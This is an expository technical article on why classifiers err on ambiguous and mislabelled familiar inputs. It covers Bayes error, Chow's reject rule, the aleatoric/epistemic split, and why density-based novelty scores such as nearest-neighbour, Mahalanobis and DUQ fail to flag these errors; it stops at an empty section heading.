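# Errors on ambiguous and mislabelled familiar inputs, and why novelty scores miss them

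## Ambiguous, mislabelled and novel inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a scanned digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9, or an ultrasound image to "cancer" or "no cancer". Its developers train it on examples that people have labelled, then test it on labelled examples they held back. The test counts an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the recorded label. Models often fail on inputs unlike their training data, so developers commonly add a second program that detects such inputs and passes them to a person, but errors can also arise in other ways.

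A classifier trained on clean scans of handwritten digits can be marked wrong in four kinds of case. The first is an *ambiguous* input, such as a 4 whose top almost closes, which half of careful readers would take for a 9. It is labelled 4, and the classifier answers 9. The second is a *wrong label*, as when an annotator hits the wrong key and labels a perfectly formed 7 as a 1, so the classifier's answer of 7 is counted as an error. The third is a *clear familiar error*, as when the classifier reads an ordinary, legible, correctly labelled 5 as a 6. The fourth is an error on a *novel* (out-of-distribution) input, a kind of image that the training data did not contain, as when the classifier reads a 3 in a photograph of a rain-streaked house number as an 8. The 4, the 7 and the 5 are all *familiar* (in-distribution) because they come from the same source as the training data.

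What sets these cases apart is P(y|x), the probability that an input x has the label y. Imagine every image that looks exactly like x, along with what each writer meant by it; P(4|x) is the share who meant a 4. For the nearly closed 4 it is 0.5, with the other 0.5 on 9. For the clean 7, P(7|x) is 1, whatever the record says. No classifier can do better at x than to answer with the most probable class, and even then it is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y|x). The average of this quantity over all inputs is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given inputs:

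$$E^* = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

If two digits in every hundred were equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 and the rest were clear, the Bayes error would be 1%, and no amount of training would bring a classifier's error below that.

*Label noise* means recorded labels that are wrong, at random or in a pattern, as when one annotator reads every continental 1 as a 7. Wrong labels in test data distort the score, and a model trained on wrong labels can also learn something false.

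Two kinds of score are meant to warn of errors. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest is the *softmax confidence*, the model's estimate of max P(y|x). This estimate can be far off. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that a network misclassified with 83% and 88% confidence. A *novelty score* measures how far an input lies from the training data. It may be the average distance to the nearest training examples, an estimate of how dense the training data are around the input, or the error that an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input) makes in rebuilding the input.

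Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random target case above a random other case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank target cases below the others. An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which cases were the target, because a score that detects nearly every rain-streaked house number may do no better than chance at detecting the nearly closed 4s.

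### Ambiguity, decision boundaries and wrong labels

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an input x truly ambiguous if P(c|x) is above zero for more than one class c. Read literally, this includes a digit that one writer in a thousand meant differently, so it is safer to require a non-negligible probability for more than one class. It matters that the definition does not involve a model, because people often call an input ambiguous when they mean that a model is uncertain about it. Retraining a network from a different random start moves its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another, but a nearly closed 4 stays just as ambiguous as it was.

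Suppose a strip of ambiguous digits separates the clear 4s from the clear 9s. A good classifier's boundary lies inside the strip. Where a worse classifier's boundary lies outside it, the classifier mislabels the clear digits between the boundary and the strip. Weiss and colleagues point out that more training examples from this gap would improve the classifier, but more examples from the strip would not necessarily do so.

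They also ran an ordinary classifier over the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and took the 300 with the highest predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. By eye, they judged 18 of these potentially ambiguous, and only a few of the 18 clearly so. The other 282 included scrawls that are not digits and normal digits that the model could not classify confidently. On data this clean, then, high entropy is weak evidence that the input itself is unclear. The judgement was their own, and they did not search the remaining 9,700 images, so 18 is not the total number of ambiguous digits in the test set.

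Unlike an ambiguous input, a mislabelled one has a recorded class with probability zero. Someone can correct the label on the clean 7, but either label is equally good for the nearly closed 4. The only improvement there is a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each class, often the share of annotators who chose it.

Labels alone will not always show whether an input is ambiguous or mislabelled. If annotators recorded one clean 7 in ten as a 1, a model that fitted their labels faithfully would give a clean 7 a probability of 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "1". It would give the same probabilities for an unclear digit that nine writers in ten meant as a 7 and one in ten meant as a 1. This may be why *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) puts labelling errors in the training data under ambiguity, along with overlapping classes. The grouping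 is convenient for a program that only has to decide whether to answer, but it hides the fact that relabelling would correct the probabilities for the clean 7 and leave the unclear digit ambiguous.

It is just as easy to slide from "the input was familiar" to "the input was ambiguous". If the classifier answers ŷ at x, its chance of being wrong splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{error at } x) = \big[1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\big] + \big[\max_y P(y \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x)\big]$$

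The left bracket is the error due to the input's ambiguity, and the right bracket is the avoidable error the classifier adds. If a digit is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, any classifier has at least a 0.4 chance of error on it. A classifier that answers 9 has a 0.6 chance of error, so the left bracket is 0.4 and the right bracket is 0.2. For the misread 5, the left bracket is 0 and the right bracket is 1.

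Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the avoidable part of the error to two gaps. The best predictor in the chosen family of models may be worse than the best possible predictor, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, and the trained model may be worse than the best in its family because data were scarce. Both gaps can occur even where training data are dense, so the error rate on familiar test inputs does not show how much of the error comes from ambiguity. Estimating that requires information about P(y|x), which a test set with one label per input does not record.

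### Two reasons to abstain

The idea that a classifier might decline to answer is older than most of machine learning. C. K. Chow proposed it in 1957 and worked out the theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule follows from a comparison of costs. Answering with the most probable class costs, on average, the price of an error times 1 − max P(y|x). Declining costs a fixed amount, for instance a clerk's time. So the classifier should decline whenever

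$$\max_y P(y \mid x) < 1 - t, \qquad t = \frac{\text{cost of a rejection}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If a misread digit costs ten dollars and a clerk's check costs one, then t is 0.1, and the machine should reject every digit whose top class has a probability below 0.9 and send it to the clerk. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, note that with M classes the top probability is never below 1/M, so the machine never rejects anything if rejection costs too much. With two classes, this happens once a rejection costs half as much as an error.

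Chow's rule is optimal in a definite sense: for a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, sets out the relation that Chow found between the error rate e(t) and the rejection rate r(t):

$$e(t) = \int_0^t r(s)\,ds - t\,r(t)$$

If t is raised slightly, the classifier accepts additional inputs whose chance of error is almost exactly t. The error rate therefore rises by t times the fall in the rejection rate, and adding up these small steps gives the formula. This means one can calculate the error rate without any labels by counting rejections at each threshold, provided that the probabilities are the true ones.

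Chow assumed that the class probabilities are known exactly, which is seldom true. Dalitz reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule may no longer be optimal when the probabilities are estimated from data, and that a separate threshold for each class can then do better. Chow also assumed that the list of classes is complete. Class probabilities always add up to one, so an input that belongs to none of the listed classes may still get a high probability for one of them. Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson addressed this problem in 1993. They renamed Chow's rejection an "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs so far from the training data that they are unlikely to belong to any known class.

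Boatas and colleagues, with Dubuisson among them, write the distance reject as a threshold on density: decline when f(x) falls below a constant, where f(x) is the density of inputs of all classes together. Put beside Bayes' rule, this shows that the two tests look at different things:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{f(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{f(x)}$$

Chow's test uses the fraction on the right, which divides out the overall density. The distance test uses only the denominator, which does not depend on how the classes share that density.

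They applied their method to monitoring catalytic converters for the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën. They had measurements from one fresh converter and from one that had aged to the legal emission limit. The program classified a reading only if one class reached a probability of 0.7 and the density was at least 0.02. They had no data from converters of intermediate age, because ageing them on a test bench cost too much. A half-worn converter is therefore a novel input, although it may seem ambiguous because it lies between the two classes.

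In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call the two kinds *ambiguity rejection* and *novelty rejection*, and these are now the usual names. "Ambiguity rejection" is less precise than it sounds, though. The survey uses it both when classes really overlap and when the model is too simple to follow the true pattern, and in the second case every input may have one evident label. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe it as abstaining close to the decision boundary, which is again a property of the model rather than of the task.

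Some methods can reject an input as either ambiguous or novel. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which outputs the set of all labels that fit the earlier examples well enough for a chosen error rate. With two classes, they treat a set containing both labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

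Much of the literature makes the same distinction using the terms *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that remains however much training data of the same kind one adds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data or knowledge and shrinks as it gets more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word.

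Ruggieri and Pugnana match ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection to epistemic uncertainty, but the misread 5 does not fit this scheme. The error is epistemic because better training would fix it, yet a novelty test would not flag the digit, since it lies in the middle of the training data.

The usual way to put numbers on the two is to consider many candidate models θ that all fit the training data, and to split the entropy H of their averaged prediction:

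$$H[Y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[Y \mid x, \theta] + I(Y; \theta \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual candidates' predictions and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information, measures how much those predictions differ and stands for epistemic uncertainty. If the averaged prediction for a digit is 50% for 4 and 50% for 9, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric when every candidate gives that same split, and all of it counts as epistemic when half the candidates give 100% for 4 and the other half give 100% for 9.

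Several papers now argue that this split does not hold. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, discuss nearly the same example, in which a learner is left with two candidate models that contradict each other. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree, which makes it maximal here. Others define it by how many models remain, which makes it close to zero, since there are only two. A third group defines it by the density of the training data, so their answer would depend on how much data lay near the input. Novelty scores rely on this last definition, under which the model's uncertainty about the misread 5 is low.

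Authors also differ on what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. When a straight line is fitted to a curved relation, some error remains even with infinite data. Some authors call this error aleatoric because more data would not remove it, while others disagree because a more flexible model would remove it.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a companion blog post by the same three authors, adds an empirical complaint. It cites a study by Mucsányi and colleagues that computed both terms for twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which means the two terms put inputs in almost the same order. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the same study as finding that the "aleatoric" term was better than the epistemic one at picking out novel inputs. These results count against the estimators more than the concepts, since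 poor approximations could produce them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers need more than the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to describe how unsure a prediction is, how much new data would change that, how accurate the model is and how scattered the data are. They propose to start from the decision at hand and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower that loss. Uncertainty is then the variance under a squared-error loss, the entropy under a logarithmic loss, and 1 − max P, the quantity in Chow's rule, under a right-or-wrong loss.

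The strongest objection is a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both what the mutual-information term measures and what more training data removes. In its example, inputs come from two regions, but all the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on region 0. For an input from region 1, the mutual-information term counts the whole uncertainty, one bit, as epistemic, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. More examples from region 0 would not reduce that uncertainty, however many were added, though a single example from region 1 would eliminate it.

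The set-up is artificial, but the conclusion does not require region 1 to be completely missing from the training data. Young shows that if a small share η of the training examples comes from region 1, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η, which for a rare kind of input can be more than anyone could realistically collect. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data of the same kind would remove and the part that only data from elsewhere would remove. The misread 5 would normally belong in the first part and the rain-streaked house number in the second.

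"Irreducible" also depends on what the input records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap along a single measured feature and separate completely once a second feature is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties together, likewise names extra measurements as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Even the coin toss gives way, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes: with the coin's physical state known in full, one could predict the fall better than chance. In symbols, for any further observation z,

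$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_y P(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

so more information never raises the lowest reachable error and may bring it down to zero. It has a price, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out: a model with more features to learn from needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up. And the observation has to bear on the question. A second photograph may settle whether a blurred shape on the road is a bag or a dog. A second scan of the nearly closed 4 shows the same ink, and there one would have to see the rest of the phone number or ask the person who wrote it.

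When a user asks a chatbot an underspecified question, the words so far do not determine the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that this uncertainty is aleatoric (irreducible) if one considers only those words, but epistemic (reducible) if the chatbot can ask a clarifying question. They follow the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that the choice of term mainly reflects which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. This seems to concede too much, because once one has fixed what the input records, which models are allowed and where new data may come from, whether an uncertainty can be reduced is a matter of fact, even if nobody can measure it well.

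Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a rejector separate from the classifier typically handles only novelty, because it can only compare an input with the training data. Weiss and colleagues give three examples of inputs that such a filter might receive in a cancer clinic. The first is an ultrasound image showing an implant of a kind rare in the training data. The right response is to ask a specialist, whose label can also be used in later training. The second is not an ultrasound image at all, and the system should refuse it. The third is an ordinary ultrasound image that does not contain enough information to tell whether the patient has cancer. If the system asks for help only when an input looks unfamiliar, a novelty filter that works as intended will stop the first two but let the third through to a one-word diagnosis, along with any clear, ordinary image that the classifier misreads.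 A specialist's second look could be enough to correct the misread image, but for the unclear one the system should request another scan or a further test, since a specialist looking at the same image faces the same P(y|x).

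## Theory: what distance from the training data can and cannot show

A novelty filter lets the unclear ultrasound image through because its score depends on where the image lies among the training images. That position does not determine how many patients with such an image have cancer.

### The same inputs with different labels

If a score depends only on p(x), the distribution that describes how often each input turns up, or on a sample of inputs from it, the images that pass any threshold can have any error rate from 0% to 100%. For example, a classifier that answers 4 or 9 could face the same distribution of images in three different cases. In the first, writers always meant the digit that the classifier answers, so its error rate is zero. In the second, they always meant the other digit, so its error rate is 100%. In the third, every writer chose the digit by tossing a coin, so any classifier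 is wrong half the time. Each image has the same score in all three cases because the calculation doesn't use labels.

The world of perverse writers is far-fetched, since a classifier trained on their labels would have learned the opposite answers, but the argument works without it. The Bayes error is 0 in the first world and 0.5, the maximum for two classes, in the coin-tossing world, yet every image has the same score in both.

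A guarantee about error requires an assumption about how labels depend on inputs. For example, if the training labels were clear and similar images nearly always share a label, a short distance to the training data is evidence that a prediction is correct. But the inputs alone cannot confirm that assumption.

Even a lot of labelled data does not remove the need for an assumption about how labels depend on the new inputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that knowing the labelled training distribution perfectly, along with the distribution of the new inputs, is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs. Further assumptions must determine P(y|x) for them.

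Suppose 90% of 9s and 30% of 4s have closed tops, the two digits are equally common in training, and the classifier labels a digit 9 if its top is closed and 4 otherwise. It is wrong 20% of the time. Then the share of closed tops among incoming digits rises from 60% to 84%. Two different changes could produce this same mix of images. If people are writing more 9s in the same handwriting as before, 90% of the digits are now 9s and the error rate falls to 12%. If instead the proportion of 9s among digits of each shape stays the same, so that a closed top is still a 9 three times in four, the error rate rises to 23%.

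Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical way to estimate accuracy. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out familiar inputs below it equals the known error rate. They then take the share of new inputs below the same threshold as the estimated error rate. The method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones across a range of image and text benchmarks. The assumption behind it evidently holds fairly well in those data sets, although their proof implies that it must fail for some kinds of change.

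The Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, has a measure of uncertainty from which the labels are visibly absent. It predicts a value at a new point x\* by weighting the values at the training inputs X according to their similarity to x\*, which a kernel function k measures. It also gives a variance for the prediction:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*,x_*) - k(x_*,X)\,\big[K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1} k(X,x_*)$$

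Here K(X,X) holds the similarities between training inputs and σ² is an assumed amount of noise. The training labels affect the prediction itself but do not appear in the variance. Let the kernel equal 1 for identical inputs, let σ² be 0.1, and put two training examples exactly at x\*. The variance drops from 1 to 0.048, whether the two examples have the same label or opposite ones. (Labels can still have an indirect influence if someone uses them to tune the kernel.)

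In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) describe this variance, for one common kernel, as roughly a constant minus p(x). They consider this a merit because they want to flag novel inputs, not ambiguous ones.

### More data brings the neighbours closer

The nearest-neighbour rule, perhaps the simplest classifier, gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, worked out how well it does with unlimited data. As the training set grows, the distance from a familiar input to its nearest neighbour shrinks to zero, so every familiar input eventually looks perfectly familiar by this measure, even though the error rate does not fall to zero.

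Let η(x) be the probability that image x is a 9. With enough data, the nearest training image to x is practically the same image, and its label is drawn independently with the same probability η of being a 9. The two labels then differ with probability 2η(1 − η). For the nearly closed 4, where η = 0.5, that probability is 0.5, however many training digits are close to it.

The average over all inputs is the error rate of the rule. Write R\* for the Bayes error and r(x) for the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), so that R\* is the average of r(x). The error of the nearest-neighbour rule is the average of 2r(1 − r). This expression curves downwards as a function of r, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average r, and with two classes

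$$R^* \;\le\; R_{NN} \;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

If the Bayes error is 10%, the nearest-neighbour error converges to a value between 10% and 18%. If the Bayes error is zero, the nearest-neighbour error also converges to zero. Cover and Hart concluded that the single nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. Researchers have also used the bound to estimate the Bayes error from the nearest-neighbour error.

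The original proof assumed that p(x) and η(x) are reasonably smooth. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two short proofs that need no such condition. One step in them is useful for a finite training set as well, because it separates the part of the error that a closer neighbour could reduce. If rₙ(x) is the chance that the rule errs at x with n training examples, and X₍₁₎ is the nearest of them, then

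$$\big|\,r_n(x) - 2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))\,\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta(X_{(1)}) - \eta(x)\big|$$

The quantity 2η(1 − η) does not depend on distance. Distance can matter only through the right-hand side, and only if η changes between the input and its neighbour. A far neighbour is as good as a near one where η is flat, but even a close neighbour may have the wrong label where η changes steeply, as it does between a legible 5 and a legible 6 that differ by one short stroke.

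### Two overlapping bell curves

A worked example gives a feeling for the sizes involved. Suppose a machine records a single number x for each digit, such as the width of the gap at the top on some suitable scale. The 4s follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, the 9s follow one with mean +1 and variance 1, and the two digits are equally common. With φ for the standard normal density,

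$$p(x) = \tfrac12\varphi(x+1) + \tfrac12\varphi(x-1), \qquad P(9 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

The best rule is to answer 9 when x is above zero. It errs when a digit falls more than one standard deviation from its own mean towards the other class, so its error rate, the Bayes error, is 15.9%. The nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited data would err 22.5% of the time, within the Cover and Hart limits of 15.9% and 26.7%.

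At x = 0, the two labels are equally likely. The density there is 0.242, its highest value, compared with 0.226 at the two class means. At x = 3, the density is only 0.027, so a density score marks the input as unusual, yet the best rule is wrong just 0.25% of the time. Density and the chance of error both fall steadily as x moves away from zero, so using low density as a warning of error ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order. This warning has an AUROC of 0.20 for detecting the best rule's errors. The true class probability reaches 0.80, the most that any score of x can achieve here, because even at x = 0 the best rule is right half the time.

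If the two classes are further apart, the midpoint does become rare:

| Class means | Bayes error | Share of inputs whose best guess is less than 90% likely to be right | Density at the midpoint | Density at a class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 15.9% | 52% | 0.242 | 0.226 |
| −2 and +2 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 0.054 | 0.200 |
| −3 and +3 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.199 |

With means of −3 and +3, a density score would flag the digits at the midpoint, which are equally likely to belong to either class. Flagging them would hardly be worthwhile, though, because ambiguity now causes only about one error in 740 digits. In this example, overlap causes many errors only when ambiguous digits are common, in which case their high density makes them look familiar.

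The Bayes error is an average weighted by p(x), so ambiguous inputs can contribute much to it only if there are many of them. But many inputs can still have low density if they are spread over a large enough region. Suppose clear 4s and clear 9s each fill an interval of width 0.1 that holds 45% of the inputs, and the other 10% are equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 and are spread evenly over an interval of width 10. The density is 4.5 among the clear digits and 0.01 among the ambiguous ones. A density threshold would catch every ambiguous digit here, even though the Bayes error is a substantial 5%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a region of high density may hold few inputs if it is small enough. Images have thousands of dimensions, which leave far more room for inputs to spread out than a line does, so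 whether a density score ranks errors backwards on real images needs to be measured.

### How the common scores work

Few detectors measure distance between raw images. Most use *features*, the list of numbers z that a late layer of a trained network produces for the input. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the kth closest training feature vector, rₖ(z). It is closely related to density, because a standard density estimate is

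$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,v_D\,r_k(z)^D}$$

where n is the number of training examples, D the number of dimensions and v_D the volume of a ball of radius one. For a fixed k, then, ranking inputs by distance and ranking them by this density give the same order, and neither calculation makes any use of which class the neighbours belong to.

Another way to estimate density is to fit a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian) to the features of each class and add the clouds up. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, do this with

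$$q(z) = \sum_c q(z \mid c)\,q(c)$$

This formula uses labels to decide which examples belong to which cloud, but the sum discards how much each class contributed. If 4s and 9s each contribute 0.02 at one point and 4s alone contribute 0.04 at another, the two points have the same density. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge this and use density only to decide whether an input is familiar. For familiar inputs, they use softmax entropy to tell clear ones from ambiguous ones.

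The class clouds themselves imply a probability for each class, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that a separate softmax layer is still needed because, in general, one cloud per class cannot give both the best density and the best class probabilities. In their synthetic example with three classes and 4% wrong labels, the clouds fitted in the usual way assign no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that the label noise has made ambiguous. *probly* (2026), which describes a current implementation of the method, also uses the softmax entropy when the task is to choose which inputs to answer.

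Another weakness of density, which Li and colleagues also note, is that it depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the machine in the two-class example recorded arctan x instead of x. Each digit would be as clear or obscure as before, with the same P(y|x). But the density at x = 3 would rise from 0.027 to 0.271, because the new scale squeezes large values together, and it would then exceed the density at x = 0, which would stay at 0.242.

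The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far z lies from the nearest class mean μ_c, in units that reflect how widely the features normally spread in each direction (the matrix Σ):

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

In the first bell-curve example, this is the squared distance to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer. It equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, although the best guess is wrong 50% of the time at x = 0 and 1.8% of the time at x = 2. The squared distance to the other mean, which is 1 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 2, would distinguish the two points, but taking the minimum discards it.

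*Deterministic uncertainty quantification*, or DUQ, has its own way of measuring closeness to a class. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replace the softmax layer with one central point, or centroid, e_c for each class and compute

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac1m\,\lVert W_c z - e_c\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

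W_c is the matrix the network learns for class c, m is the number of coordinates of the centroid, and ℓ sets how quickly K_c decays with distance. K_c is 1 at the centroid and close to 0 far away. The classifier predicts the class with the largest K_c and treats the prediction as uncertain when that value is small.

Unlike the scores above, DUQ can respond to ambiguity because of its training loss. For an input that has label c with probability P, the expected loss for that class is −P log K_c − (1 − P) log(1 − K_c), which is smallest when K_c = P. If training reached this ideal, a clear 4 would have a value near 1 for "4", and the nearly closed 4 would have 0.5 for both "4" and "9". This requires the network to place the two centroids close enough together for one input to be near both. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on two overlapping normal distributions and found that it placed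 the centroids this way, with uncertainty highest in the overlap.

A largest value of 0.5 shows only that the input lies about 1.2 times ℓ from its nearest centroid. A novel shape could lie at the same distance from the "4" centroid and far from the "9". Mukhoti and colleagues object that an ambiguous input between two centroids looks just like an unfamiliar one, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge having no formal way to distinguish the two. A detector built on DUQ may therefore flag an ambiguous digit, but a developer who mistakes it for a novel one would collect more digits of that shape, and annotators would disagree about those just as much.

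### Features carry some information about labels

The label-swap argument holds without exception for scores computed from the raw inputs. It needs a qualification for scores computed from a network's features, because the network learns those features from labels. Different training labels would have led to different features, and so to different distances between the inputs.

A trained network tends to gather the examples of each class into a cluster. An ambiguous input may land in the gap between two clusters, where a density or Mahalanobis score can flag it. Whether the score flags it should depend largely on the training set. If unclear digits were common in that set, their features probably fill the gap, so a new unclear digit has plenty of neighbours. If the developers removed unclear digits before training, the gap may be empty. A flag then correctly indicates that the classifier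 was trained on few such inputs, but it doesn't show that a second reader would be just as unsure.

Learning features from labels does not restore a guarantee either. After training, the features are a fixed function of the input, so the thought experiment applies again to any later input. Learned features can also leave out what makes an input unusual. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, the label depends only on the sign of one measurement, x₁, and a second measurement, x₂, is irrelevant. An input with x₂ = 1000 lies far outside the training data, but nothing in training requires the network to keep x₂ in its features. Li and colleagues make the same point about a classifier of cats and dogs, which may place an aeroplane firmly among the cats or the dogs because it never learned what distinguishes both from aeroplanes.

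Developers can counter this by constraining the network so that different inputs keep different features. DUQ does this by penalizing the network's gradients, and Mukhoti and colleagues do it by restricting its weights. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the reliability of such single-network methods still depends on architecture and training.

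### Scores that compare one class with another

A score that keeps the second distance can detect overlap. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the *trust score*. For each class they may first discard a fraction of the training examples that lie in sparse places, since these may be outliers, and they call what remains H_c. For a classifier that answers ŷ, the score is

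$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest } H_c \text{ with } c \neq \hat y}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } H_{\hat y}}$$

A score of 5 means the nearest other class is five times as far from the input as the predicted class. A score near 1 means the two classes are about equally close, and a score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

The density formula given earlier shows what such a ratio measures. If one uses the kth nearest neighbour within each class, the volume and k cancel, and what remains is approximately

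$$\left(\frac{P(\hat y \mid x)}{P(c \mid x)}\right)^{1/D}$$

The overall density p(x) cancels, leaving the odds between the classes, which Chow's rule needs and pure novelty scores lack. However, the exponent makes the ratio much less sensitive to those odds when the data have many dimensions. In one dimension, odds of 99 to 1 give a ratio of 99. In 20 dimensions, the number to which Jiang and colleagues reduced the network features in their larger image tests, the same odds give a ratio of 1.26, while even odds give 1. With a finite sample, random variation in the distances can easily hide such a small difference. This fits their finding that the trust score beat the model's own confidence on data with few dimensions but added little or nothing on data with many. If the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, the exponent depends on that lower dimension, so the loss of sensitivity is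 sometimes smaller than the number of features suggests.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the trust score, though it is narrower than the name suggests. Under their conditions, a sufficiently low score means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently high score means that it agrees. They note that this differs from predicting errors, since even the best classifier is wrong half the time when two labels are equally likely. Of the two parts of error distinguished earlier, the trust score addresses the avoidable part. The guarantee also fails where it would be most useful. Its margin of error grows as the distances shrink, and at a point inside the dense regions of both classes, both distances go to zero and neither the low-score nor the high-score condition can hold.

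Distance ratios can fail too, by making a novel input look ambiguous. An input at distance 100 from the 4s and 101 from the 9s has a ratio of 1.01, close to that of a digit midway between the two. For this reason, older work on classifiers that compare inputs with stored prototypes used separate measures for novelty and ambiguity. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) reviews methods that use the smallest distance as an outlier score and others that look for ambiguous regions near the decision boundary.

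What would the best score for catching errors look like? Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, answer this with a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best score is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right divided by the density of inputs that it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{right})}{p(x \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \times \text{constant}$$

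so p(x) cancels here as well. Rarity matters to the best score only so far as the classifier is more often wrong on rare inputs.

Heng and Soh turn this into a distance score by splitting the training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then comparing the new input's distance to its nearest neighbours in each group. The classifier gets many training examples wrong in a zone of overlap, so the score can reflect the overlap even where training examples are dense. The method needs training mistakes, however, and a network that has memorised its whole training set, including the ambiguous and mislabelled digits, makes none.

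If the system should also refuse novel inputs for their own sake, two numbers are necessary. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule from the costs involved. Let a be the cost of rejecting a familiar input and b the cost of accepting a novel one, with the remaining weight, 1 − a − b, on misclassifying a familiar input. The system should reject x when

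$$(1-a-b)\,\big[1-\max_y P(y \mid x)\big] + b\,\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)} > a$$

The bracket on the left is the quantity in Chow's rule, and the fraction measures novelty. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. A coin-toss digit contributes 0.35 through the bracket, so the system rejects it however familiar it is. For a digit with a 10% chance of error and a density ratio of 0.2, the two terms add up to 0.11, which is just enough for rejection, though neither term is enough alone.

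Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, arrive at a rule with the same structure. They warn that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can learn the rule from familiar data alone, because the fraction depends on what the novel inputs are like. They propose also using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel inputs, such as a system might collect in use.

### Wrong labels at a constant rate

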